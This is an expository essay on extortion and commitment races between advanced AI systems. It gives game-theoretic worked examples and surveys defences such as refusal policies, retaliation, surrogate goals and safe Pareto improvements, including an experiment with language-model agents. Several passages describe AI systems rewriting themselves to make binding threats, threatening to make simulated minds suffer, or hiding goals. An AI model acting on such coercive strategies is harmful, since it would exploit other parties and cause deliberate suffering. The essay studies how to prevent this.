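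Bob may also misjudge Alice. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will carry out her threat, he expects to lose 5 units by refusing and 10 by paying, so he refuses. If she was fully committed, she then carries it out. Alice can make her threat more believable by carrying out a small part of it first, but then the animals suffer even if Bob pays.

Reputation can make a failed threat worth carrying out. Suppose Alice plans to threaten twenty other agents for 10 units each, and hurting the animals would make each of them 1 percentage point more likely to give in. By hurting them, she would gain 20 × 0.01 × 10 = 2 units on average and lose 1. Bob may have similar reasons to refuse, because paying Alice would invite others to threaten him. Both could be acting sensibly, and the animals would suffer because neither wanted to look weak. But reputation can also restrain Alice. *Factors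 of extortion scenarios* predicts that in most cases a known extortionist would lose more from others' reluctance to deal with it than it would gain from their fear.

Advanced AI systems might not need a reputation to make their threats credible. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that some groups could modify themselves, or form binding commitments, to produce what others regard as bad unless those others give in to their demands. Alice could rewrite herself to want to hurt the animals if Bob refuses, or hand the decision to a machine that she cannot stop. Bob would have excellent reason to believe her. But if she had misjudged him, or if her message never arrived, she could not back out. If Bob had meanwhile bound himself to refuse, they would be in a commitment race, in which each tries to commit first.

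Better prediction might not prevent this. Suppose Alice and Bob can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. Alice might see that Bob would refuse, and so not threaten him. Or Bob might see that Alice has committed to carrying out her threat, and give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious reason to expect one outcome over the other. If only one of them can predict the other, the poorer predictor may even have the advantage, because it can commit first, knowing that the better predictor will see the commitment and have to respond to it.

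### How much harm a small share of resources could do

The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in 2019 that strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Its main historical example of the danger was the Cold War. The Center did not estimate how often AI systems would make threats or carry them out, so its claim rests mainly on how bad the threats could be.

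In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse's notes, a civilization spends 1 per cent of its resources on carrying out the worst threats it can and the other 99 per cent on the best things it can. If a unit of resources does as much harm in the first use as it does good in the second, the civilization achieves 99 − 1 = 98 per cent of the best possible value, only 2 percentage points less than if it had carried out no threats and spent everything on the best things. But if the harm counts 100 times as much as the good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1 per cent, and the future is worse than nothing.

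In draft work that allows for uncertainty about morality, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. Threats that used 1 per cent of resources would then lower the total value by between 5 and 11 percentage points, and the total would become negative once they used between about 9 and 20 per cent. These figures assume that all other resources are used perfectly. If the rest of the civilization achieved only a tenth of what it could, and bads counted ten times as much as goods, using 1 per cent of resources on the worst threats would cancel all the good. MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth 5 to 10 per cent of the best that is feasible.

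Much also depends on how a moral view adds up good and bad. On some views, value has an upper limit, so a civilization with enough flourishing lives gains almost nothing by adding more. Such a view might apply the limit to the combined total of goods and bads, or it might count them separately. If it counts them separately, a huge civilization soon reaches the limit on goods, and further happiness cannot make up for further suffering.

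MacAskill and Moorhouse work out what each kind of view implies if executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources. A "mostly-great" future has at least half the value of the best feasible future.

| Limit on how good the future can be | How the view counts goods and bads | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Together, with similar weight | Mostly great |
| Yes | Together, with bads weighing much more | Not mostly great |
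| Yes | Separately, with a limit on bads at least as large as the limit on goods | Neutral at best |
| Yes | Separately, with no limit on bads or a far larger one | Probably worse than nothing |
| No | Together, with similar weight | Uncertain |
| No | Together, with bads weighing much more | Not mostly great |

The fifth row is uncertain mainly because groups with different ideals have less to gain from trade if value has no upper limit, since each group then wants as many resources as possible. Threats have little to do with this uncertainty. In most of the other rows, preventing threats from being carried out would greatly improve the outcome, so MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend trying hard to do so, even if it requires considerable sacrifice.

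The amount of suffering is the same in every row, and the views differ only on whether happiness elsewhere could outweigh it. If we count only suffering, the most important part of the argument is that threateners choose harms for how bad they are. A civilization that spent 1 per cent of its resources on carrying out threats might therefore contain more suffering than one that spent 10 per cent on carelessly run digital workers.

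Nobody has a well-supported estimate of the share that threats would use. MacAskill expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. He suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. Public evidence is also scarce. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who say they have not studied threats deeply, report that writers are reluctant to spread their work on the subject because merely learning about it can make threats more likely. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), much of its research on when and how to intervene against s-risks is not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot check how strong the unpublished case is.

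### Refusing every threat

If Bob always refuses and everyone knows it, q is 1 and Alice can expect only to lose k, so a calculating Alice would leave him alone. Some theories of rational choice support refusing even when paying looks better at the moment of decision. Under these theories, Bob should follow the policy that would have served him best before anyone threatened him. If Alice chooses her targets by predicting their answers, his policy of refusing may already have prevented many threats.

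But a policy of refusal makes the remaining threats more likely to be carried out. Suppose Bob faces 100 threats like Alice's and refuses a fifth of them. Threateners carry out those 20, causing 1,000 units of suffering, and collect 800 units of resources from the other 80. If he refuses every threat, threateners will carry out each one they still make. This reduces the suffering only if it deters more than 80 of the 100 threats. It might deter nearly all of them, but not those from agents who doubt his resolve, who want to frighten somebody else, or who committed to their threats before they heard of his policy.

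Governments have had trouble keeping to such a policy. The members of the G8, a group of large economies, promised not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but according to *Factors of extortion scenarios* only the United States and Britain kept the promise. The essay suggests that other governments may have had less prestige to lose by paying. A compassionate AI might find refusal especially hard, since it would have to let a billion minds suffer to protect others who might never be in danger. Potential threateners would know this and might doubt that it would refuse.

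AI systems might make a policy of refusing to give in to threats more believable by showing their source code or binding themselves in advance. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that commitments can serve either to make threats or to defend against them. Limiting one use without limiting the other is hard. Refusal would also shift threats onto other agents, because if Alice can tell who never gives in, she will threaten those who might.

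Other proposals assume that some threats will still fail and aim to reduce the harm when they are carried out. For example, a surrogate goal would make an AI take threats against something whose loss would be harmless as seriously as threats against what it really cares about. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes such changes to how agents bargain as attractive because they can reduce the harm from conflict without giving either side more bargaining power.

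### Retaliation

Retaliation increases what a threatener loses by carrying out a threat. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000. By the formula above, the threat pays if Bob's chance of refusing is below two thirds. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out the threat would then cost her $2,500, so it pays only if his chance of refusing is below about 29 per cent. But if she presses her button anyway, they lose $13,500 between them instead of $10,500.

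A compassionate Bob would need a way to hurt Alice without causing more suffering, such as seizing her hardware. He might also ask others for help. Two possible targets could promise to defend each other, or a large coalition could agree to punish every extortionist. Most agents should favour such a coalition if they expect to be targets as often as threateners, because extortion destroys more than it transfers. However, each agent would benefit from the coalition even if it didn't contribute, and agents that expect only to make threats would oppose it.

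Coalitions are likely to be weakest where victims need them most. Powers can unite against Alice if she threatens something many of them value, but if she threatens simulated minds and only Bob cares about them, the others may see no reason to fight on their behalf unless they object to extortion itself. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI could make cyberattacks more powerful without improving defences equally, which would make coercion easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. Neighbours might see weapons kept for retaliation as weapons for making threats, which would give them a reason to arm as well.

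### Laws against threats

Many human societies punish extortion, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this may be one of the main reasons it is fairly rare in daily life. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that powers with different values could agree on a law that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that such a law would last. Present laws punish threats of violence and some kinds of blackmail, but they allow many ways of pressuring someone who cares about others. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money on the grounds that he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her.

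Elhauge's test might help lawmakers define extortion more clearly, since it would forbid threats to do what the threatener would never otherwise have done. An AI could dispute what it would have done, and a court might have to simulate the AI to find out. The AI could also change its goals before making any demand. If Alice gives herself a desire to run miserable simulations and then offers to stop if her demand is met, she can truthfully say that she would run them anyway, so a court would have to ask why she acquired the desire.

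The law would also need someone to enforce it, and an enforcer that nobody could resist would make the civilization a singleton. If the most powerful members can resist, the law restrains them only as long as the others are willing to act together against them.

### The record among states

States have no such enforcer, yet this kind of extortion seems rare among them. Governments often threaten each other with war or sanctions, but they seldom threaten to torture strangers just because a foreign government would care about the victims. This is some reason to expect less extortion in a divided AI civilization than the simple model suggests.

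However, the conditions that restrain states may not last. Few governments would give up much to save strangers abroad, so threatening those strangers gains little. Torturing many people also requires many willing helpers and is hard to hide. An AI might be able to run suffering minds on its own hardware, without helpers, and it might face a rival that cared about them all. If the simulated minds could not feel anything, carrying out the threat would harm nobody, although the target might not know that.

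The human record is also short. During the Cold War, two blocs threatened each other with nuclear weapons for about forty years and never carried out the threats. If the chance of an executed threat had been 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of one in forty years would have been only 0.4 per cent. Over 100,000 years at the same rate, one would be almost certain. To avoid one, a divided civilization that lasted that long would need a much lower rate than anyone could confirm from human history.

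## When both sides commit first and their demands clash

Extortion can turn into a race between Alice and Bob to commit first. Committing first can be just as valuable in ordinary bargaining, where neither wants to hurt anyone and both want the larger share. But if they commit at about the same time to demands that add up to more than there is to share, neither can back down and they fight.

### The race to commit

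In the game of Chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, leaving the other to swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that AI systems could get caught in a similar contest. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how they came to face their options. Such an agent gives in to a believable threat when it expects resisting to turn out worse, and it makes threats when it expects others to give in. Among such agents, the first to commit largely decides what the other will do.

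Committing "first" here means committing before learning the other agent's demand, and it depends only loosely on timing. If Bob discovers Alice's demand by simulating her, that is as bad for him as watching her commit. Both would be safer if they learned more about each other before committing, but each can gain by committing while still ignorant.

Even a commitment to resist bullies can lead to conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob each resolve to fight anyone who demands more than a fair share, and each picks a definition of fairness before learning the other's. Kokotajlo's example uses two definitions from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 10 units of hardware, and Alice can use all 10 but Bob only 5. The Nash solution gives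 them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice about 6.7 and Bob about 3.3. If Bob has adopted the Nash solution and Alice the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each will see the other's demand as bullying. In Kokotajlo's version, two AI systems with such commitments meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

Kokotajlo holds these views tentatively and does not consider disaster the default outcome. People rarely get locked into such fights, but they also find it hard to bind themselves. For example, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to commit to it. An AI might only have to alter its code to bind itself.

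### Dividing ten units

Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 units to divide, and each must commit to a hard or soft demand without seeing the other's choice. A side that makes a hard demand insists on 7 units and goes to war if the other won't concede them. A side that makes a soft demand asks for 5 but accepts 3 if the other's demand is hard. The table gives Alice's payoff, then Bob's.

| | Bob is hard | Bob is soft |
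|---|---|---|
| **Alice is hard** | −20, −20 | 7, 3 |
| **Alice is soft** | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

If Bob could see that Alice had committed to 7, he would take 3 rather than lose 20. When neither can see the other's commitment, Alice has to guess. Let p be the probability that Bob makes a hard demand. On average, a hard demand gives her 7(1 − p) − 20p = 7 − 27p, and a soft one gives her 5(1 − p) + 3p = 5 − 2p. These are equal when p = 0.08. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both behave alike and neither could gain by changing, each makes a hard demand 8 per cent of the time. The chance of a clash is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64 per cent.

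This low figure depends on accurate beliefs. If Alice thinks Bob has only a 5 per cent chance of making a hard demand, she expects 5.65 from a hard demand and 4.9 from a soft one, so she always makes the hard demand. If Bob makes the same estimate about her, a clash is certain. In a large population where 30 per cent of agents make this mistake and the rest make soft demands, 9 per cent of meetings end in a clash, about 14 times the equilibrium rate. Mistakes can also prevent clashes, since two agents that both overestimate the chance of facing a hard demand will both make soft ones.

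Clashes are also rare in this example because Alice and Bob lose so much in them. If each lost only 2 units instead of 20, each would be hard about 29 per cent of the time, and about 8 per cent of meetings would end in a clash. Wars that mainly harmed simulated minds neither of them cared about could therefore be both common and terrible.

### Credibility and transparency

The example already assumes perfect credibility, which doesn't help once both sides have made hard demands. Transparency prevents a clash if one side sees the other's commitment in time. But it also makes committing more attractive, because Alice's commitment can influence Bob only if he knows about it. Suppose that when both agents attempt a hard demand, there is a 50 per cent chance that one of them, chosen at random, notices in time and settles for 3. Hard demands are now less dangerous, so in equilibrium each agent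 attempts one 16 per cent of the time instead of 8. The chance of a clash doubles to 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.5, or 1.28 per cent. If one of them notices 90 per cent of the time, each attempts a hard demand 80 per cent of the time, and the chance of a clash rises to 6.4 per cent. Perfect detection would eliminate clashes, but in this example the chance stays above the original 0.64 per cent until detection is more than 99 per cent reliable.

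### Waiting to learn more

In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), agents choose what to learn about each other as well as what to demand. Each agent eventually hands its bargaining to a program, much like the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's will concede, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if Bob refuses. Before they know each other's programs, the agents can commit to part of a strategy, spend time thinking or improving their abilities, or open and close channels for learning about each other's commitments. Once both agents know each other's programs, the programs exchange demands. The agents then either divide the prize or do whatever they had planned to do if bargaining failed.

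The model covers only two agents, with fully credible commitments and no private information, so it leaves out reputation and most of the causes of war Fearon described. Demands can still clash. Alice might close a channel while she develops a better program, so that Bob gains nothing by committing to a high demand in the meantime. But Bob might do the same, and then neither would see what the other was doing.

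Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. *Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why he might not. Alice can have her program demand more from anyone who looks first, since someone who looks is probably willing to adapt. Suppose it demands 7 if Bob has looked and makes the soft demand if he hasn't. Bob then gets 3 by looking, but 7 by committing blindly to a hard demand. He can't confirm that her program works this way without looking, and if it demands 7 either way, his blind commitment leads to war. Whether he takes the risk depends on what he believes about her and how much he fears war.

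*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist another's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the proposal, and now suggests only that it might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

Another suggestion is that agents should be *updateless*, meaning they follow the policy that would have seemed best before they learned anything about the other side. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those made by an agent that had overlooked a reasonable standard of fairness. But two updateless agents would each ignore the other's demands, so they would again be playing Chicken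 without seeing each other's choice.

### The case against assuming equilibrium

If agents have reasons to stay ignorant of each other, their beliefs may well be wrong when they commit. DiGiovanni therefore distrusts the usual method of predicting how rational agents will bargain, which is to look for a Nash equilibrium. There, each agent's strategy is the best response to what the others actually do. The 8 per cent solution above is a Nash equilibrium, and Alice and Bob would need accurate beliefs to reach it. But gathering enough information to form accurate beliefs may leave an agent with a worse deal.

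Alice could learn something from Bob's past behaviour, but he may have changed his mind since, and he may never have bargained over such high stakes. She could also ask herself what she would do in his place. DiGiovanni thinks this would work only between agents that reason in similar ways, and that rational agents could fall into several groups that can't predict one another accurately. DiGiovanni recommends asking what each agent could plausibly believe about the other, and what it would do given that belief. By this method, the chance of a clash could be 0.64 per cent, but it could also be zero if everyone expected hard opponents, or close to 100 per cent if everyone expected soft ones.

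### Falling back to another round

Clifton suggests making commitments in layers. If the agents' first demands are incompatible, they try to resolve the clash through a second bargaining process, then a third, and so on. If the second process always gave Alice and Bob 5 units each, two hard demands would lead to an even split instead of a war. But each would have a reason to commit to a hard demand in the second process too, so the race would start again there. DiGiovanni raises a similar problem for any program that lowers its demands when it detects a clash, because the other side can gain by demanding more from it. The soft demand in the example has this weakness, and an agent who makes it gets only 3 units against a hard demand.

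An unreliable second process could be worse than none. If it settled 90 per cent of clashes at 5 units each, the arithmetic would be the same as for 90 per cent detection, and the chance of war would be 6.4 per cent, compared with 0.64 per cent without the process. If it gave each side only 2 units, the chance of war would be about 1.5 per cent, because a less generous compromise does less to encourage hard demands.

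### Yudkowsky's rule for disagreements about fairness

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposes a rule for compromising without rewarding greed. Alice accepts a bargain she considers unfair only if Bob also gets less than he would have got from a fair one. In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of a game in which they earn 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. If Alice considers 12 each fair, she refuses a deal that gives her 9 and Bob 14. She also refuses 11 for herself and 13 for him, even if he sincerely thinks that fair, because accepting would reward people for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. But she can accept 10 for herself and 11 for him, because both do better than 8 and Bob still gets less than the 12 she considers fair, so he gains nothing from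 the disagreement.

Each agent can prepare a series of such compromises, each slightly worse for both sides than the one before. Unless one agent has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should find a compromise that both accept.

The rule works well if both agents adopt it, but DiGiovanni describes a case in which one might not. Friendly is an aligned AI, and Clippy is a misaligned one that is sure Friendly will back down and doesn't much mind a fight. Clippy may refuse to adopt the rule because it expects Friendly to demand more once the worst outcome is no longer possible. Friendly could promise not to, but to prove it, Friendly would have to show how it would have behaved if Clippy had refused, which may be harder than proving what it will do now.

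A simpler policy is to demand a fair share and refuse greedy demands often enough to make them unprofitable. In the ten-unit example, if Alice refuses 8 per cent of demands for 7 units, Bob can expect 0.92 × 7 − 0.08 × 20 = 4.84 from making one, which is less than the 5 he would get by being soft. This deters him only if he takes her policy into account. DiGiovanni points out that he may ignore it to avoid being exploited, just as Alice ignores his. If he commits to 7 anyway, they fight 8 per cent of the time.

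Alice and Bob could avoid clashing demands if they reasoned so similarly that each could count on the other to choose the same fair division. DiGiovanni doubts that advanced AI systems in general would be this similar. Even if they accepted the same theory of rational choice, they might frame the problem differently or have learned from different opponents. Copies of a single system would be more likely to coordinate in this way.

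### How people handle commitments

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of players divide 12 euros, with one proposing a division and the other accepting or rejecting it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. When only responders could commit to a minimum in advance, they typically committed to about half or slightly more, although selfish responders should have insisted on 10 euros. When both players could commit at the same time, both tended to commit to about half. In the late rounds, players lost almost nothing to disagreement in either version, but they still lost a significant amount when nobody could commit.

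These players shared an obvious standard, the equal split, and had only a few euros at stake. AI systems with different values might have no such standard for dividing computing power or territory. DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents would accept a fair demand than a greedy one. But an AI that cared little about the damage from a war might still risk one.

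### When there are many powers

Even rare clashes would add up in a civilization with many powers. If every pair played the ten-unit game once and clashed at the equilibrium rate, ten powers would have 45 meetings and about a 25 per cent chance of at least one clash. A thousand powers would have 499,500 meetings and about 3,200 clashes, though many of these might be small. Clashes might also come in groups, because a power committed to an unusual standard of fairness would apply it to everyone it met.

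Powers could instead bargain together. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models negotiations in which each player can announce the least it will accept, and the announcement then binds it with some probability. If agreement must be unanimous, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, and an efficient one exists only if there are few enough players and their commitments are likely enough to bind. If agreement needs only a majority, even a very large one, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the majority can leave out anyone who demands too much. A divided civilization could use majority rule to avoid many clashes if the powers left out accepted the result. But a power strong enough to fight the decision would still have a veto in practice, and a reason to commit early to using it.

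## Bargaining methods that make failed threats harmless

Surrogate goals are meant to redirect threats towards something harmless, so that nobody suffers when the threatener carries one out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first account of them in 2017 and coined the term.

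### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that expects death threats and gives itself an additional fear that someone will make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If it fears the sphere enough, extortionists can threaten to make one instead of threatening to kill. If the agent then refuses their demands, the worst they do is make a useless metal sphere.

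*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a more ordinary example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's AI agent decides how to respond. He makes it give as much weight to preventing Alice from burning $100 as to preventing her from spending it on the advertisements, so she can now threaten to burn the money instead.

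Suppose Alice would gain $1,000 if Bob left the market, which would cost him $2,000. She can threaten to run advertisements that would cost him $5,000, or to burn money, which would cost him nothing. Carrying out either threat would cost her $100, and Bob's agent refuses 20 per cent of the time in both cases. Alice therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 100 = $780 from either threat. Bob expects to lose 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 5,000 = $2,600 if she threatens him with advertisements, but only 0.8 × 2,000 = $1,600 if she threatens to burn money. Replacing the first threat with the second therefore makes Bob better off, and Alice has no reason to object.

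In the model of extortion used earlier, a surrogate goal leaves x, k and q unchanged and reduces D, the suffering from an executed threat, to zero. For example, a compassionate AI might learn to care as much about avoiding wasted computing power as about preventing the torture of the minds that Alice could run on it. It would still give in as often as before, and Baumann warns that extortionists could therefore take its resources and grow more powerful.

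### What a surrogate goal needs in order to work

Carrying out the surrogate threat should take Alice about as many resources as carrying out the real one. If it takes more, she will stick to the real threat, and if it takes fewer, extortion becomes more profitable. Baumann also warns against surrogate goals that make threats less profitable, because threateners might harm what Bob already cares about to punish him for adopting one.

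Equal costs are hard to maintain. Better mining could make platinum spheres cheap, for example. Alice may also know things about her costs that Bob doesn't, such as how a threat would affect her reputation. Baumann (2019) set out to model this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Suppose Alice's cousin owns the advertising agency and secretly refunds half the price. The advertisements then cost her only $50, so she has no reason to switch to burning $100.

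DiGiovanni suggests compensating threateners for switching to harmless threats. For example, Bob's agent could be as likely to give in when Alice threatens to burn $100 as when she threatens to spend $110 on advertisements. This would persuade Alice to switch if she pays full price for advertisements. But if her cousin gets them for her at a lower price, she would need a discount of more than half, which would make extortion much cheaper for other threateners.

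Bob's agent must also be as willing to give in as before. If it takes the surrogate threat less seriously because burning money is harmless, Alice will go back to advertisements. If it treats both threats alike, she has no reason to prefer either. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the real threat. But if Alice then ignored the surrogate goal through incompetence, his agent would refuse more real threats than before.

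Finally, Alice must believe that Bob's agent has the surrogate goal. Once the agent wants to prevent money from being burned, it has a reason to hide that goal, so Baumann suggests announcing the change beforehand. An AI could also have the goal from the start, and Alice might be able to check this by simulating the AI. If she doesn't believe the agent has the goal, she makes the same threats as before, and Bob is no worse off.

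The surrogate goal shouldn't affect the agent's other decisions. For example, an agent whose surrogate goal is to prevent money from being burned shouldn't start working on fire safety. The agent could care only about money burned to carry out a threat, but then it would have to distinguish threats from trades, which is difficult. Baumann also suggests choosing a surrogate harm that can grow without limit, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

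Surrogate goals would have a further problem in a divided civilization. Suppose ten compassionate powers care about the same simulated minds. Alice can put pressure on all ten at once by threatening those minds. If each power has a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals puts pressure on only one power, so she may prefer to threaten the minds. Baumann proposes that agents with similar values adopt similar surrogate goals. But each agent might prefer an unusual one, to avoid having to give in when extortionists target the others, and Baumann has no clear solution to this.

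### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could be equally willing to give in to real and surrogate threats. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

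They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to real ones.
- A three-step method asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as a real one, and respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so when the model responded it didn't know that the original threat was harmless.
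- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. They compared how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the real one, squared the difference, and averaged over the scenarios. For example, if the rates were 43 and 40 per cent, the squared difference would be 0.0009. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse.

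The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was using this as a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed them by slightly over 5 per cent when models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 per cent when they didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more often.

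The models were already old when the results appeared in April 2026. They included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned two years earlier. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until the researchers added instructions against this. Newer models might do better with a simple prompt.

The experiment also tested only the target of the threat. No threatener chose between advertisements and burning money, so the results don't show that surrogate goals deflect threats. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might respond to hostile advertisements with friendly ones. There is no obvious equivalent response to burning money.

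### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Surrogate goals are meant to be *safe* Pareto improvements, which achieve this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea for players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players trust their representatives' skill but cannot say how likely the representatives are to make each move.

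Let Π(G) be the outcome that the representatives would reach in game G, and let uᵢ be the value of an outcome to player i. The players can change the game to G′ by telling their representatives to ignore some moves or to value outcomes differently. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, with certainty,

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i.

Proving this usually requires assuming that the representatives never choose a move when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their moves can be paired so that each player's payoffs in one are its payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

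*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Alice and Bob can each dare or swerve. Bob can also concede, which gives Alice 8 and him nothing, but swerving is always better for him than conceding. Before playing, they agree to choose between tokens marked "dare" and "swerve", and to let the tokens determine their real moves and any payments between them. The table lists Alice's payoff first.

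| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so both players should choose as they would have in the original game. If Alice's token is "dare" and Bob's is "swerve", Bob really concedes, and Alice gives him 3 of her 8. If both tokens are "dare", the players draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they really crash and a 7 in 12 chance that they both swerve. Each gets −2 on average instead of −9. Neither player is ever worse off than in the original game, even if each was sure that the other would swerve.

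This method doesn't work for every game. In the ten-unit game from the discussion of commitment races, two hard demands lead to a war in which each side loses 20 units, and every other outcome shares out all 10 units. Raising one side's payoff in those other outcomes would lower the other side's, so the payoffs of 3, 5 and 7 must stay the same. Multiplying the payoffs by a number and adding a constant can't keep those three the same without also keeping −20 the same, so the war remains just as harmful.

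Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by letting the players sell a bet to an outsider. If both make hard demands, Alice and Bob divide the 10 units equally instead of fighting, and each pays the outsider 25 units. Each still ends up with −20, so neither has a new reason to make a hard demand. An outsider who expects a clash 0.64 per cent of the time would pay up to 0.0064 × 50 = 0.32 units for the bet, which Alice and Bob can share. The outsider must have no influence on their choices, and Alice and Bob must together be able to pay 50 units in a dispute over 10.

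### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study a more direct method. They define a safe Pareto improvement as any change to the agents' strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever those strategies were, and better off in at least one case. In their model, agents delegate decisions to programs that can read each other's code. Each program starts with a default strategy, which can be as aggressive as its owner likes. If both programs can renegotiate and their defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, each proposes a better one. The programs carry out the proposals if they match and otherwise follow their defaults.

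For example, Alice and Bob could bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if bargaining fails they will accept the result of a simulated war, or of a lottery weighted by their chances of victory. The simulation would have to leave out anyone who could suffer, or it would only move the harm into the simulation. DiGiovanni mentions a historical precedent in single combat, where two champions fought in place of their armies.

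DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding renegotiation never lowers an agent's expected payoff if the agent is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. The agent gets what it would have got anyway if the proposals don't match, and does at least as well if they do. The researchers also assume that agents choose to renegotiate when they expect it to make no difference.

Alice and Bob could still clash over what to propose, so each program lists a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's list. If the lists overlap, a shared rule chooses from the outcomes they have in common. Under similar assumptions, each agent prefers a list that guarantees it at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. In the ten-unit game, this is 3 units each instead of −20. The guarantee rules out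 the war, though the division may still be unfair and some of the units may still be wasted.

These proofs assume an idealized world in which agents know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently, and can verify how each program would have responded to a different opponent. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need independent choices, but says that this needs more checking. DiGiovanni also accepts the objection that the published procedure offers a fallback even to opponents that renegotiate aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, though nobody had confirmed it when the agenda appeared.

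### Why agents might refuse

Even if everyone would gain from a safe Pareto improvement, an agent may expect to do better by opting out. The Center on Long-Term Risk names three obstacles: the incentive to make higher demands, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and disagreement over which improvement to choose.

Like a second round of bargaining, a fallback can encourage higher demands. Suppose that in the ten-unit game, two hard demands give each side 3 units instead of leading to war. A hard demand then does better than a soft one against a soft opponent, and no worse against a hard one. If both sides make hard demands every time, each gets 3 units, compared with an average of 4.84 in the original equilibrium. The fallback would still protect any bystanders, but Alice and Bob would have good reason to reject it.

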